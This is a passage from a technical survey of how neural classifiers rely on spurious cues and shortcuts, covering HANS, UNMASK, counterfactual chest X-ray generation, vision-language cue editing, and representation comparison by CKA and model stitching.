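|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% | 93.7 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 14.6 |

Between the first and sixth pass, BERT-base's HEUR fell by 75 points while its ordinary accuracy rose by only 0.7. Its final HEUR was almost as good as BERT-large's, but the two columns before HEUR show a large difference between the models. BERT-base answered "entailment" for 62.0% of the pairs where that was right and 56.5% of those where it was wrong, so it barely distinguished the two kinds of pair. For BERT-large, the figures were 82.6% and 32.0%.

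With two equally common labels, HEUR depends only on how often a classifier predicts "entailment". Labels chosen by coin toss would also give an expected HEUR of 0. The sum of the two accuracies is also needed because it exceeds 100% only if the classifier can distinguish the two groups.

This check applies to the 100 copies of BERT. The copy that scored 55% on the inconsistent pairs scored at least 93% on the consistent ones, for a sum of at least 148%. The copy that scored 5% on the inconsistent pairs scored at most 98% on the consistent ones, for a sum of at most 103%. The first copy is therefore much better at telling the two groups apart, not just less likely to answer "entailment".

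McCoy, Min and Linzen stopped training after three passes through the data, and Bandel and colleagues' results also suggest that some copies may simply be slower to abandon the shortcut. But Juneja and colleagues found that, during training, only the paraphrase classifiers near the border between clusters tended to move to the larger one. Those in the middle of the smaller cluster moved further from the border, so some differences between seeds may persist with longer training.

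### Rules that separate completely

Artificial tasks make the cause of a failure easier to identify, because the experimenter knows which rules fit the training data. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that always moves the first auxiliary verb instead produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" In the training examples for this task, both rules gave the same question.

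The study used 50 random seeds for each mixture of training data, and all the models scored 100% on ordinary test sentences. On sentences that separate the two rules, every run that stabilized ended with accuracy near 0% or near 100%, while other runs swung back and forth throughout training. The mixture determined how often each outcome occurred. Models were more likely to learn the grammatical rule if the data also included sentences to copy in which a clause interrupts the main sentence, as in the unicorn example. Without such sentences, none of the 50 models learned it.

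Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found similar groups among 270 small classifiers that judged strings of brackets. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also correctly nested. All the classifiers reached at least 99% accuracy on data of this kind. On strings with equal numbers but incorrect nesting, one group followed the counting rule and another the nesting rule. A small third group judged these strings by their first bracket, although it could not have been using that rule on ordinary strings. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, while two- and three-layer networks could learn either main rule, depending on seed and training settings.

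### Larger models and newer tests

Larger models rely less on word overlap. In Bandel and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa-large averaged 96% on the overlap subset of HANS after six epochs, so that subset is no longer very informative about such models. PAWS-QQP remained difficult, with a best overall accuracy of 56.6%.

Runs still differ, however. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters three times each, using only 128 examples. OPT-30B, trained on the SNLI dataset, scored 96.1% on ordinary SNLI pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. It scored 58.8% on HANS (standard deviation 5.6) and 49.7% on PAWS (standard deviation 4.1).

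Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether a model that does well on one diagnostic set does well on others. They scored each model repeatedly during training and removed the part of each score that the model's ordinary accuracy predicted. The remaining parts of the scores on two sets were positively correlated in some models and negatively correlated in others, with no overall pattern. A good score on HANS therefore does not guarantee a good score on PAWS, even for the same model.

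Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, found that BERT-base averaged about 52% on all of HANS over three seeds, compared with 74.5% for RoBERTa-base. One method for reducing reliance on shortcuts raised BERT's average to 63.8%, but the runs still differed on HANS, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, compared with 0.3 on MNLI.

Further training can also change how much a classifier relies on a shortcut without changing its ordinary accuracy. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, continued to fine-tune classifiers built on the language model Llama-2-7B. When the classifiers were already well trained, neither original nor machine-written examples improved MNLI accuracy much, but HANS scores still changed and sometimes fell. When they used examples selected so that overlap always meant "entailment", accuracy on the HANS pairs that contradict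 the overlap shortcut fell towards zero.

Another weakness of public diagnostic sets is that recent language models may have seen the test pairs during pretraining. Boglioni and colleagues checked for this, with mostly inconclusive results. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) notes that nearly all research on altered entailment pairs predates models trained to follow instructions, which developers usually test without fine-tuning them for the task. The study therefore includes newly written pairs that none of its models could have seen, to separate shortcut use from memory of the test.

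## Cues that nobody planted

HANS tests for shortcuts its makers already suspected, and Lubana and colleagues planted their own box cues. Two networks can respond the same way to every cue in such tests and still differ on a cue the tester never thought of. For example, two X-ray classifiers might both ignore a planted box while one bases its diagnosis on a tube in the patient's chest.

To test for a cue like the tube, the experimenter has to find attributes that might serve as cues, then change each one while leaving the rest of the input alone. Planting a cue avoids both tasks.

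### Finding cues in text

Ravuru and Srivastava automate both tasks for text classifiers. Their program, UNMASK, searches 5,000 training examples for superficial patterns, then tests whether a trained classifier uses them. It works as follows on the entailment dataset MNLI.

1. The language model GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences, for example by checking whether they share more than two words. This produced 625 candidates.
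2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code does what its description promises, and the program merges duplicates. This left 172 patterns.
3. The program runs every pattern on all 5,000 examples and looks for patterns that occur more often with one label than with the others. The link must also hold in the 30% of examples that the program sets aside for this check. It keeps the ten patterns with the best combined score for strength, frequency and precision.
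4. The program then brings in the trained classifier. It selects examples that contain a pattern but do not have the label the pattern predicts. If the classifier gives that label more often here than on examples without the pattern, it may be using the pattern. All ten patterns passed this screening for both BERT and RoBERTa.
5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B checks the label. The program counts the pattern as a cue if its removal lowers the classifier's average probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points and the drop is statistically significant.

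The table shows five of the ten patterns. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern.

| Pattern | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Drop in that label's probability | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 points | Both models |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 points | Both models |
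| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 points | Both models |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 6.8 points | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 points | Neither model |

The program confirmed nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same result for all three random seeds. Both models received the same rewritten examples, so these results already compare two networks on cues that nobody planted.

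A classifier does not necessarily use a strong link in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither model uses the one in the last row, but their test had only 27 rewritten examples and may have been too small to detect the effect. The drop was about as large as for some confirmed patterns.

Small samples also make the models harder to compare. The tests of the three patterns confirmed only for BERT used 78, 75 and 47 examples. A significant drop for one model and a non-significant drop for the other do not prove that the models differ. To compare them, an experimenter should subtract one model's drop from the other's for each example and test whether the average difference is zero. The evidence for a real difference is clearest for the fourth pattern in the table, where RoBERTa's average probability barely changed.

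If an example contains several of the patterns, GPT-4o removes them together. This exposes redundant cues, which removing one pattern at a time could miss because a network could still use the others. But when several patterns are removed together, the drop is only an upper limit on what any one of them contributes.

### How reliable the search and the rewrites are

A reviewer checked 100 accepted rewrites, half from MNLI and half from a collection of online comments. The correct label stayed the same in 94, and the pattern was gone in 98. Most failures were subtle, such as replacing "never" with "rarely".

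The online comments also show roughly how much the search misses. Human annotators had marked mentions of eight demographic groups, and toxicity classifiers are known to use such mentions as cues. UNMASK found patterns covering six of the eight groups without seeing these annotations. A simpler search for the ten single words most strongly linked to a label found only insults. Neither method can find a cue such as topic or writing style unless someone can express it as a rule about the text.

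On two collections of film reviews, the program confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test. These were words such as "terrible" and "superb", and removing them changed the average probability by less than one point. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the correct result, because such words express the opinion that the classifier should detect. The classifier may still use these words, because a rewritten review had to remain positive or negative, so other words presumably conveyed the same opinion.

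The result suggests that rewriting alone does not greatly lower a classifier's confidence, which matters because every rewrite changes the wording as well as the cue. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested the language model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical questions about individual patients. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, but paraphrasing a sentence instead changed 14.1%. Without the paraphrase comparison, the first figure would have suggested a strong dependence on gender.

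Yang and colleagues therefore propose comparing each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the words. When they used this comparison to reanalyse a study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. But the comparison still showed a clear gender bias in a task where models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

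A comparison of two models needs this paraphrase control for each model. Suppose a gender swap changes 15% of one model's answers and 5% of the other's, while a paraphrase changes 14% and 4%. The first model is more sensitive to wording, but these figures are not evidence that it relies more on gender.

### Generating the counterfactual picture

Some visual attributes affect the whole picture, so an experimenter can't change them by editing a few pixels. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) built an image generator, RadCF, that estimates how a patient's X-ray would have looked under other conditions. They used it to test classifiers for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

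The cue was the direction of the X-ray beam. The beam usually passes from back to front through patients who can stand, and often from front to back through patients who are too ill to stand. The direction affects how the image looks, so a classifier can use it as a cue if the direction predicts the disease.

The researchers controlled the strength of this natural cue by drawing training sets with ten levels of bias from one pool of patients. In the least biased set, 17.9% of the back-to-front X-rays and 9.9% of the front-to-back X-rays showed an effusion. In the most biased set, the figures were 81.0% and 0.6%.

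They then gave each classifier real test X-rays and generated versions with the opposite beam direction. The share of diagnoses that changed rose from 11% at the lowest bias to 47% at the highest. On the real X-rays, the AUC was between 0.72 and 0.84 at all ten bias levels. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. The AUC stayed this high partly because the test X-rays had the same bias as the training data, so using the cue still helped.

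As a control, Xing and colleagues altered the real X-rays without a generator, by mirroring them, shifting them slightly or changing their colours. The share of diagnoses that changed stayed flat as the bias increased, so the biased classifiers were not simply more sensitive to any alteration.

### When the generator changes more than the cue

The mirrored and shifted X-rays never passed through the generator, so they cannot show whether it changes other things along with the beam direction. The researchers separately used other classifiers to check which attributes stayed the same when the generator changed the beam direction. The patient's apparent sex still matched the original in 94.8% of the pictures, but the presence of an effusion matched in only 72.6%. Some of these mismatches are probably errors by the checking classifier. But if the generator adds or removes fluid, a classifier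 that correctly detects this will change its diagnosis, and the test will count the change as reliance on the beam direction.

A better control is to have the generator reproduce the original picture without changing the attribute. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes doing this for photographs, using the image model Gemini both to regenerate the originals and to produce the counterfactuals, so that both had the same style. The acceptance rate for the 936 generated candidates was 54.5%, ranging from 36.4% for changes in the number of objects to about 90% for changes in colour or shape.

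Another problem arises if the same generator produces both training and test pictures. Xing and colleagues tried to repair their biased classifiers by adding X-rays with a changed beam direction to the training data. A classifier trained this way could learn to give consistent answers on that generator's pictures while still relying on the beam direction in real X-rays, so they used one version of RadCF for training and another for testing.

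At the highest bias, the repair reduced the share of changed diagnoses from 59.3% to 11.5%. Duplicating the rare combinations of disease and direction reduced it only to 46.8%, and ordinary image augmentation did not reduce it. The safeguard is partial because two versions of one generator may share some flaws. The 59.3% figure for the unrepaired classifiers also varied widely across five training runs, with a standard deviation of 19.7 points.

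Even the measured success rate of an edit depends on which classifier scores it. Six independently trained classifiers scored whether RadCF had succeeded in adding or removing an effusion. The success rate ranged from 32.0% to 47.2% for the same images, but all six classifiers ranked the competing generators in nearly the same order.

Comparing two classifiers on the same pictures may be more trustworthy than relying on absolute figures for either one. To compare two X-ray classifiers, an experimenter can give both the same original X-rays, faithful copies made by a generator, and generated versions with a different beam direction. Subtracting each classifier's response to the copies from its response to the changed versions removes the effect of the generator's style, but not the effect of unintended changes that occur only when the beam direction changes. If one classifier was trained on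 generated pictures, the test pictures should come from a different generator, because otherwise the comparison favours that classifier.

### Letting the classifier guide the search

RadCF can change only attributes that its developers trained it to control. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead search for any small edit that changes a classifier's answer. Their method applies to classifiers that take both a picture and a text, such as an X-ray and a medical report. Generators propose edits to both, and the search keeps those that make the original answer less likely.

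The method then measures how much the picture and the text contributed. Let v be the log-odds that the classifier gives to its original answer, which is the logarithm of that answer's probability divided by the probability of all others. The calculation starts from the edited picture and text and restores one of them at a time:

picture's contribution = v(original picture, edited text) − v(both edited)

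text's contribution = v(edited picture, original text) − v(both edited)

Any further change in v when both are restored is their interaction. In one example, a classifier diagnosed a collapsed lung even though the report ruled it out. The picture accounted for 86.8% of the total contribution, and removing a feature related to a tube changed the diagnosis.

Hasić and colleagues checked the method with planted cues whose location they knew. One was a hospital marker in 6% of the chest X-rays in a collection of 2,182 studies. The edited region scored 0.84 for overlap with the marker, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another was a small corner mark in 2% of a set of digit pictures, where the overlap was 0.97.

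The method chooses predictions for a person to inspect by looking for contributions that are unusual for that classifier. A rare hospital marker stands out, but a cue that the classifier uses on most inputs can look normal. Comparing two networks' contributions on the same input can avoid this weakness. Each search for edits follows one classifier's scores, so the experimenter should run it for both networks and test both networks on both sets of edits. An edit that changes only one network's answer points to a possible cue that the other doesn't use.

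### Showing only the object or only the cue

Masking avoids the need to generate a realistic replacement. Dembinsky and colleagues used it in their experiments with the coloured square, the matching background and the colour cast, where the task was to recognise pictures of clothing pasted onto photographs. They showed the trained classifiers two kinds of masked picture. One kind contained only the clothing on a plain background. The other contained only the cue, for example the coloured square on the same plain background. They summarise the results as

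foreground preference = accuracy on objects alone − accuracy on cues alone

A positive value means the classifier does better with the object, and a negative value means it does better with the cue. As with the HEUR score, a comparison of two networks should include both accuracies, not just their difference.

The ResNet-18 relied more on the square than on the clothing, even when the square matched the clothing in only half of the training pictures. When the background or the colour cast matched the clothing that often, the network was mostly more accurate on the clothing alone than on the cue alone. As these cues became more reliable, accuracy on the cue alone increasingly exceeded accuracy on the clothing alone.

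The object-only pictures resemble the cue-removed set because in both the cue is absent and the object determines the correct answer. The cue-only pictures resemble the image-replaced set because in both the original object is gone and the cue determines the correct answer, but the image-replaced set also contains another object that competes with the cue. A network that has learned the cue but relies on the object whenever the two conflict would score high on the cue-only pictures and low on the image-replaced set. The cue-only score therefore measures whether a network can use the cue, and the image-replaced score is needed to test whether it still does so when an object contradicts the cue.

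Masking can test for unknown cues because the experimenter only has to know where the object is. If one network loses much more accuracy than another when a plain background replaces everything outside the object, it probably relies more on something in the original background. A control with ordinary replacement backgrounds would show whether the plain background itself caused the loss.

Masking by outline cannot isolate a cue within the object, such as its texture, or one that covers the whole picture, such as a colour cast. Removing a shirt along its outline also leaves its shape visible, so Dembinsky and colleagues cover the clothing with a circle in one of their training methods.

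### Test sets that share the shortcut

Instead of editing data, a developer could test networks on data from another source, hoping that the shortcuts in the training data no longer work there. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined this assumption for models that answer questions by selecting words from a given text. They took five popular models trained only on the SQuAD dataset and added several of their own.

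Earlier research had identified shortcuts in this task, such as choosing an answer that appears near the question's words in the text. For each of five shortcuts, the researchers divided SQuAD's test questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it could not. They measured a model's reliance on the shortcut as its relative loss of accuracy on the second group. They then ranked the models by average reliance and compared this ranking with the models' accuracy on other datasets.

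They also trained a RoBERTa-large model on each dataset and measured how much it relied on the same shortcuts. The table shows both results. In the middle column, 1 means that more accurate models always relied less on the shortcuts, and 0 means that the two rankings were unrelated.

| Dataset | Agreement with the ranking by shortcut reliance | Reliance after training on this dataset |
|---|---|---|
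| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

The models trained on the other datasets also relied on SQuAD's shortcuts, some of them about five times as much as the model trained on SQuAD. The researchers conclude that the datasets contain the same types of shortcut. Testing a model on a dataset that other people collected from other texts can therefore fail to expose its reliance on shortcuts, because the same shortcuts can raise its score there too.

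SearchQA and NaturalQuestions were worse than SQuAD's own test questions for judging reliance on shortcuts. Good overall agreement did not guarantee a good choice of the best model either. A developer who chose the top model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could get one that relied 23% more on shortcuts. The right-hand column does not predict which datasets make good tests, since TriviaQA taught the shortcuts strongly but also gave the best ranking of the models. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the unusual text formats of SearchQA and NaturalQuestions distort their rankings. With so few models, the exact correlations are uncertain.

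If two models agree on a new test set, they may share a shortcut that also works there. Or one may use the shortcut while the other understands the text, but the two approaches give different answers on too few questions to reveal this. More questions of the same kind would not separate these cases. The developer can instead divide the questions by whether a suspected shortcut solves them and compare the models on the questions where the shortcut fails. This requires no edits to the questions, but as with HANS, one group may be harder for other reasons, so the developer should compare both models on both groups.

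### Comparing large models by editing cues

Recent studies have applied cue editing to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, compared open models on questions such as "is there a TV?" They edited 100 pictures so that a cue suggested the wrong answer, and measured

reliance = error after the misleading edit − error after a control edit

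To test the influence of the surroundings, they erased an object from a picture but left the things that usually accompany it. For the control, they used the same edited picture but asked about an unrelated object that was also absent, so any damage from the erasing was present in both conditions. To test the influence of written text, they pasted a sentence into the picture denying that a visible object was there, and for the control they pasted one saying it was there.

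Among 18 models, reliance on text was a poor predictor of reliance on the surroundings (rank correlation −0.34, 95% interval −0.76 to 0.20). A model that resists one cue may therefore be easily misled by another. On a version of the waterbird task, misleading text in the picture changed the answer of Qwen2.5-VL-3B but not that of LLaVA-1.5-7B, while a misleading hint in the question changed LLaVA's answer but not Qwen's.

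Reliance also helps predict how models will compare on new data. If a single cue misleads on a share d of the questions, the predicted error is

error = error on ordinary questions + reliance × d

Suppose one model has an ordinary error of 5% and a reliance of 40 points, and another has 15% and 10 points. If the cue misleads on a third of the questions, both have an error of about 18%. The first model is better if the cue misleads less often than that, and the second is better if it misleads more often. Two models can therefore have equal accuracy on a test set only because of how often the cue misleads there.

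Mohammad and Younis tested such predictions on new pictures where most questions were misleading. On two collections, choosing a model by this formula instead of by ordinary error lowered the chosen model's error from 30.4% to 18.8%. On a third, it brought no improvement, contrary to their prediction. Reliance on a word pasted into a picture also predicted which models would be misled by handwritten stickers in real photographs. The rank correlation was 0.93 among nine models that they had not used to design the score.

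A model may show low reliance on a cue because it can't detect the cue, rather than because it is good at resisting it. LLaVA-1.5 couldn't read the pasted words, so they had little chance of misleading it. Before concluding that two models both resist a written cue, an experimenter should check that both can read it.

An experimenter can also leave the cue alone and edit the part of the picture that determines the answer, much as in the image-replaced set. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes such a test with 197 pairs of pictures, where the edited version shows an unfamiliar number of parts, such as an animal's legs. The model Qwen-3B counted correctly in 138 of the originals but in only 6 of the edited pictures. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the original number for the edited picture too, apparently relying on what such animals usually look like.

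*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) applies a similar comparison to eight vision-language models. It separates wrong answers that follow the familiar association from other wrong answers, much like the earlier count of errors that matched the box.

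## Comparing internal representations of networks with known cues

Tests with altered inputs compare the answers of two networks. Researchers can also compare the networks' internal representations, which are the numbers computed in their hidden layers. This comparison requires no list of suspected cues, so it might reveal a difference that nobody thought to test. Networks with planted cues are a good check on such methods, because the experimenter already knows which pairs rely on different features.

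### Two ways to compare hidden layers

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two networks arrange the same set of inputs. For n pictures, a layer's outputs form a table with one row per picture and one column per unit. Let A and B be the tables for the two networks, with the mean of each column subtracted. As Balogh and Jelasity (2024) write it in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, the linear version of CKA is

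CKA(A, B) = ‖BᵀA‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ × ‖BᵀB‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The value is high if both networks represent the same pairs of pictures as similar. It is 1 if the tables match after a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 if no unit in one network correlates with any unit in the other. Reordering the units doesn't change it, so the experimenter need not align the networks first.

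The CKA value also depends on the pictures used to compute it. Suppose one bird classifier has a single hidden unit that outputs the shape s, which is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. Another has a single hidden unit that outputs the background b, which is 1 for water and −1 for land. If the two kinds of bird are equally common, CKA is the squared correlation between s and b. It is 1 if shape and background always match, 0.81 if they match in 95% of the pictures, and 0 if the backgrounds are random. On ordinary pictures, two networks that use completely different cues can therefore have a high CKA, just as they can have similar accuracy.

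Model stitching tests whether the late layers of one network can use what the early layers of another compute. The experimenter takes the early layers of a front network f and the late layers of an end network g, and joins them through a small trained layer T:

h(x) = g_late(T(f_early(x)))

The layers of f and g stay fixed. T multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds a constant, and in convolutional networks it does the same at every position in the picture. The usual method, task loss matching, trains T so that the stitched network h predicts the correct labels. Direct matching instead trains T to reproduce the end network's own representation, by minimising the average of

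‖T(f_early(x)) − g_early(x)‖

By the usual criterion, two networks are compatible at a layer if h is at least as accurate as g.

As a basic check, Balogh and Jelasity tested whether each method rates every layer as more similar to itself than to any other layer of the same network. They used ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. CKA and direct matching always did, but task loss matching did so for only 64% of the ResNet layers and 24% of the transformer layers. They argue that when T is trained for accuracy, it tends to produce signals that are unlike any the end network normally receives but still lead to the right label.

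A harder check is whether CKA can find the corresponding layer in a separately trained network of the same architecture. It succeeded 96% of the time for the ResNets but only 35% for the transformers, so its reliability depends on the architecture.

### Stitching a colour network to a digit network

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together networks that they had trained to rely on different features. They placed handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with one colour for each digit, and made variants of this dataset to control what a ResNet-18 could learn. They trained the digit network and the colour network on digits with randomly coloured backgrounds, using the digit as the label for the first and the colour as the label for the second. They trained the patch network on plain patches of colour.

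They trained T on the original pictures, in which digit and colour match. The table gives accuracies on test pictures of the same kind, averaged over five runs, with T placed before the first of the network's four main blocks.

| Front network | Accuracy on its own | Accuracy when stitched to the digit network |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on matching digits and colours | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Digit network | 97.8% | 99.5% |
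| Colour network | 100% | 99.9% |
| Patch network | 68.6% | 99.9% |

Every combination is more accurate than the digit network alone (97.8%), so all of them count as compatible by the usual criterion. Smith and colleagues found the same result at the other four layers they tried. Stitching the digit network to itself also raises its accuracy by 1.7 points, so T does more than translate between representations. T may have learned to use the colour, which predicts the label in these pictures.

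The colour network's early layers could still pass on the outline of the digit, although the network doesn't need it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues used the patch network as the front network and trained and tested T on plain patches. The end network had learned only from grey digits and recognised 99.0% of them. The stitched network labelled 100% of the patches correctly at every layer, although the patches contained no digits.

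They then removed the front network. For each of the ten classes, they drew one random list of numbers, the size of a layer's output, and made 6,000 noisy copies of it. After they trained T to transform this noise, the digit network classified it at least as accurately as it classified digits. The same method worked on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which was 76.1% accurate on photographs. With noise for 1,000 classes, the stitched accuracy was below 5% when the noise was inserted before the first and second blocks, 96.6% before the third, and 100% at later layers.

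These results make sense given what T has to do. The front network's outputs form one cluster per class, and T only has to move each cluster to a place that the end network assigns to the right label, regardless of what distinguished the clusters. In one experiment, Smith and colleagues stitched a network to itself with all the labels shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 had to come out as an 8. This succeeded in the later layers, although the network represents a 7 and an 8 differently. When they made the noise clusters wider, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0%, which supports the explanation that stitching depends on separate clusters.

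On this evidence, a successful stitch shows at most that the front network separates the classes, and sometimes it doesn't show even that. Front networks with random weights also raised the digit network above its baseline, presumably because background colour is easy to recover from almost any early layers.

A failed stitch is also hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues joined a standard ImageNet network, which favours texture, to a network that Geirhos and colleagues had trained to favour shape. With the texture network in front and the stitch before the last layer, the combination reached 74.3% accuracy, compared with 60.2% for the shape network alone. With the shape network in front, it reached at most 49.2%, compared with 76.1% for the texture network alone. If stitching measured shared features, the order should matter less. Smith and colleagues suspect that the shape network separates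 the classes less well, but T may also have needed more training. Each ImageNet result comes from a single run.

### Pictures that one network cannot tell apart

The colour network can be stitched to the digit network because T trains only on pictures where both cues point to the same label. Athanasiadis and colleagues address this with a three-step method that changes the pictures T trains on. It uses identically represented inputs, which are different pictures that produce almost the same output at a given layer of the front network.

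1. For each training picture x, start with random noise x′ and adjust its pixels over 200 steps to minimise

 ‖f_early(x′) − f_early(x)‖ / ‖f_early(x)‖

2. Train T on the new pictures, so that the stitched network's output for x′ matches the end network's output for x′.
3. On ordinary test pictures, measure how well the stitched network's outputs agree with the end network's.

Suppose the front network uses only coloured pixels that mark the class, and the end network recognises objects. For a picture of a cat, the new picture reproduces the effect of the coloured pixels on the front network but need not contain a cat. The end network's output for the new picture then has little to do with cats, and T learns to map the front network's representation of a cat picture to that output. The stitched network therefore gives the same kind of output on an ordinary picture of a cat, and disagrees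 with the end network. If both networks ignored the same details, both would classify the new picture as a cat, and T would learn a useful translation.

The method only works if T is trained on the end network's outputs. If T is trained on the correct labels instead, its training targets don't reflect how the end network responds to the new pictures. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained T on labels as a control. Similarity stayed about as high as in standard stitching, so the new pictures had kept the information that the front network needed.

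They stitched four kinds of ResNet-18 to the same end network, trained on CIFAR-10: the end network itself, one trained with a different seed, one trained mostly without labels, and one trained on CIFAR-10 images with coloured pixels that revealed the class. This last network scored only slightly above chance on images without those coloured pixels, while ordinary networks did about equally well with and without them. The pixel network and the end network therefore rely on different features, and a correct comparison should find this difference.

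Standard stitching gave high similarity in the deep layers for all four networks. With identically represented inputs, the pixel network's agreement with the end network quickly fell to chance as T moved deeper. The other networks' agreement also fell, but more slowly the closer their training was to the end network's. Agreement here is the probabilistic measure described earlier, divided by the larger of the two networks' agreements with themselves, so that identical outputs score 100% even when both networks have low confidence.

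A stitched network can also use a cue that neither of its halves has learned, because T can learn it. To measure this, Athanasiadis and colleagues took a front network trained on ten classes of ImageNet and an end network trained on CIFAR-10, neither of which had seen the coloured pixels. They trained T on CIFAR-10 pictures with the pixels and calculated

excess agreement = agreement with matching pixels − agreement with pixels swapped between classes

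This is the stitching counterpart of comparing the cue-kept and cue-randomised sets. In standard stitching, the excess was clearly above zero for every way of training T, and larger when the pixels for a class always appeared in the same place. With identically represented inputs, it was much smaller, often close to zero. The excess was also near zero when random noise replaced the pixel patterns, which left no cue to exploit.

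Robust networks are trained on adversarial examples (pictures with small changes designed to cause errors). Standard stitching had suggested that they were similar to ordinary networks, but the new method changed that conclusion. With identically represented inputs, pairs of robust networks agreed more than pairs that included an ordinary network.

Unlike the test with four altered test sets, this method needs no list of changes, because the search can alter anything the front network does not respond to. But most of the resulting pictures would never occur in use, so a difference on them may not matter. The method can also miss features that only the front network uses. If the front network uses both the pixels and the object, while the end network uses only the object, the new pictures should preserve the object, and T may train well despite this difference. An experimenter should therefore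 also swap the two networks and repeat the test.

Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only image classifiers and had no independent measure of true similarity to check their results against. No method of training T was best for every network design. On larger images, one method failed to stitch a vision transformer to itself, even though a T that left the signals unchanged would have worked perfectly. A low score can therefore come from poor training of T, so the experimenter needs the same two controls as in the CIFAR-10 experiment: a network stitched to itself and a pair of networks that differ only in their seed.

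### Which measures separate networks by their cues

CKA is one of many measures that compare representations without stitching. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 of them, partly by checking whether they could separate networks by how much each relied on a planted cue.

For the image version, Klabunde and colleagues added a coloured dot at a random place in each training image. Each class had its own colour, and the dot had the correct colour in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the images. They trained five networks at each level and tested their accuracy on images with randomly coloured dots. The more reliable the dot had been in training, the more accuracy the networks lost. They dropped the 25% and 50% levels because accuracy did not separate the networks clearly enough, which left three groups of five.

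They then ran all the networks on one fixed set of test pictures with random dots and compared their last hidden layers. A good similarity measure should rate two networks from the same group as more similar than two from different groups. To score each measure, they ranked all pairs by similarity and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every same-group pair ranks above every mixed pair. Fifteen networks form 105 pairs, and 30 of these are same-group pairs, so a random ranking would score about 0.29.

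Klabunde and colleagues repeated the test with text and with graphs, which are sets of linked items, such as photographs that share a location. The cue was a special token at the start of each film review sentence in the text version and an extra input that indicated a class in the graph version. The table gives the scores of six measures for one network design and one dataset of each type.

| Measure | What it compares | Pictures (ResNet-18) | Graphs (GraphSAGE) | Text (BERT) |
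|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | Similarities between all pairs of inputs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Distance after the best rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Jaccard similarity | Each input's ten nearest neighbours | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| GULP | Predictions of linear models built on the representation | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| SVCCA | Correlations between the main directions | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.36 |
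| Magnitude difference | Length of the average representation | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.35 |

On the pictures, 12 of the 24 measures separated the groups perfectly and another five scored at least 0.97. The weakest were mostly simple statistics, such as the length of the average representation. On the graphs, 12 measures were also perfect, but only nine of them had been perfect on the pictures. On the text, no measure scored above 0.64, and CKA was only slightly better than a random ranking.

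Representations can therefore clearly reflect a planted cue, and CKA can detect it in some networks. But the test also depended on altered inputs. Klabunde and colleagues grouped the networks by their accuracy on inputs with random cues, and they also used inputs with random cues to compare the representations. If the dots had matched the class in every test picture, the measures might have separated the groups less well, as in the example with birds and backgrounds.

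For BERT, testing the classifiers' answers worked better than comparing their internal representations. Accuracy with random tokens clearly separated the three groups, but the representation measures mostly did not. The classifiers started from different pretrained models, and differences left over from pretraining may have outweighed the effect of the cue.

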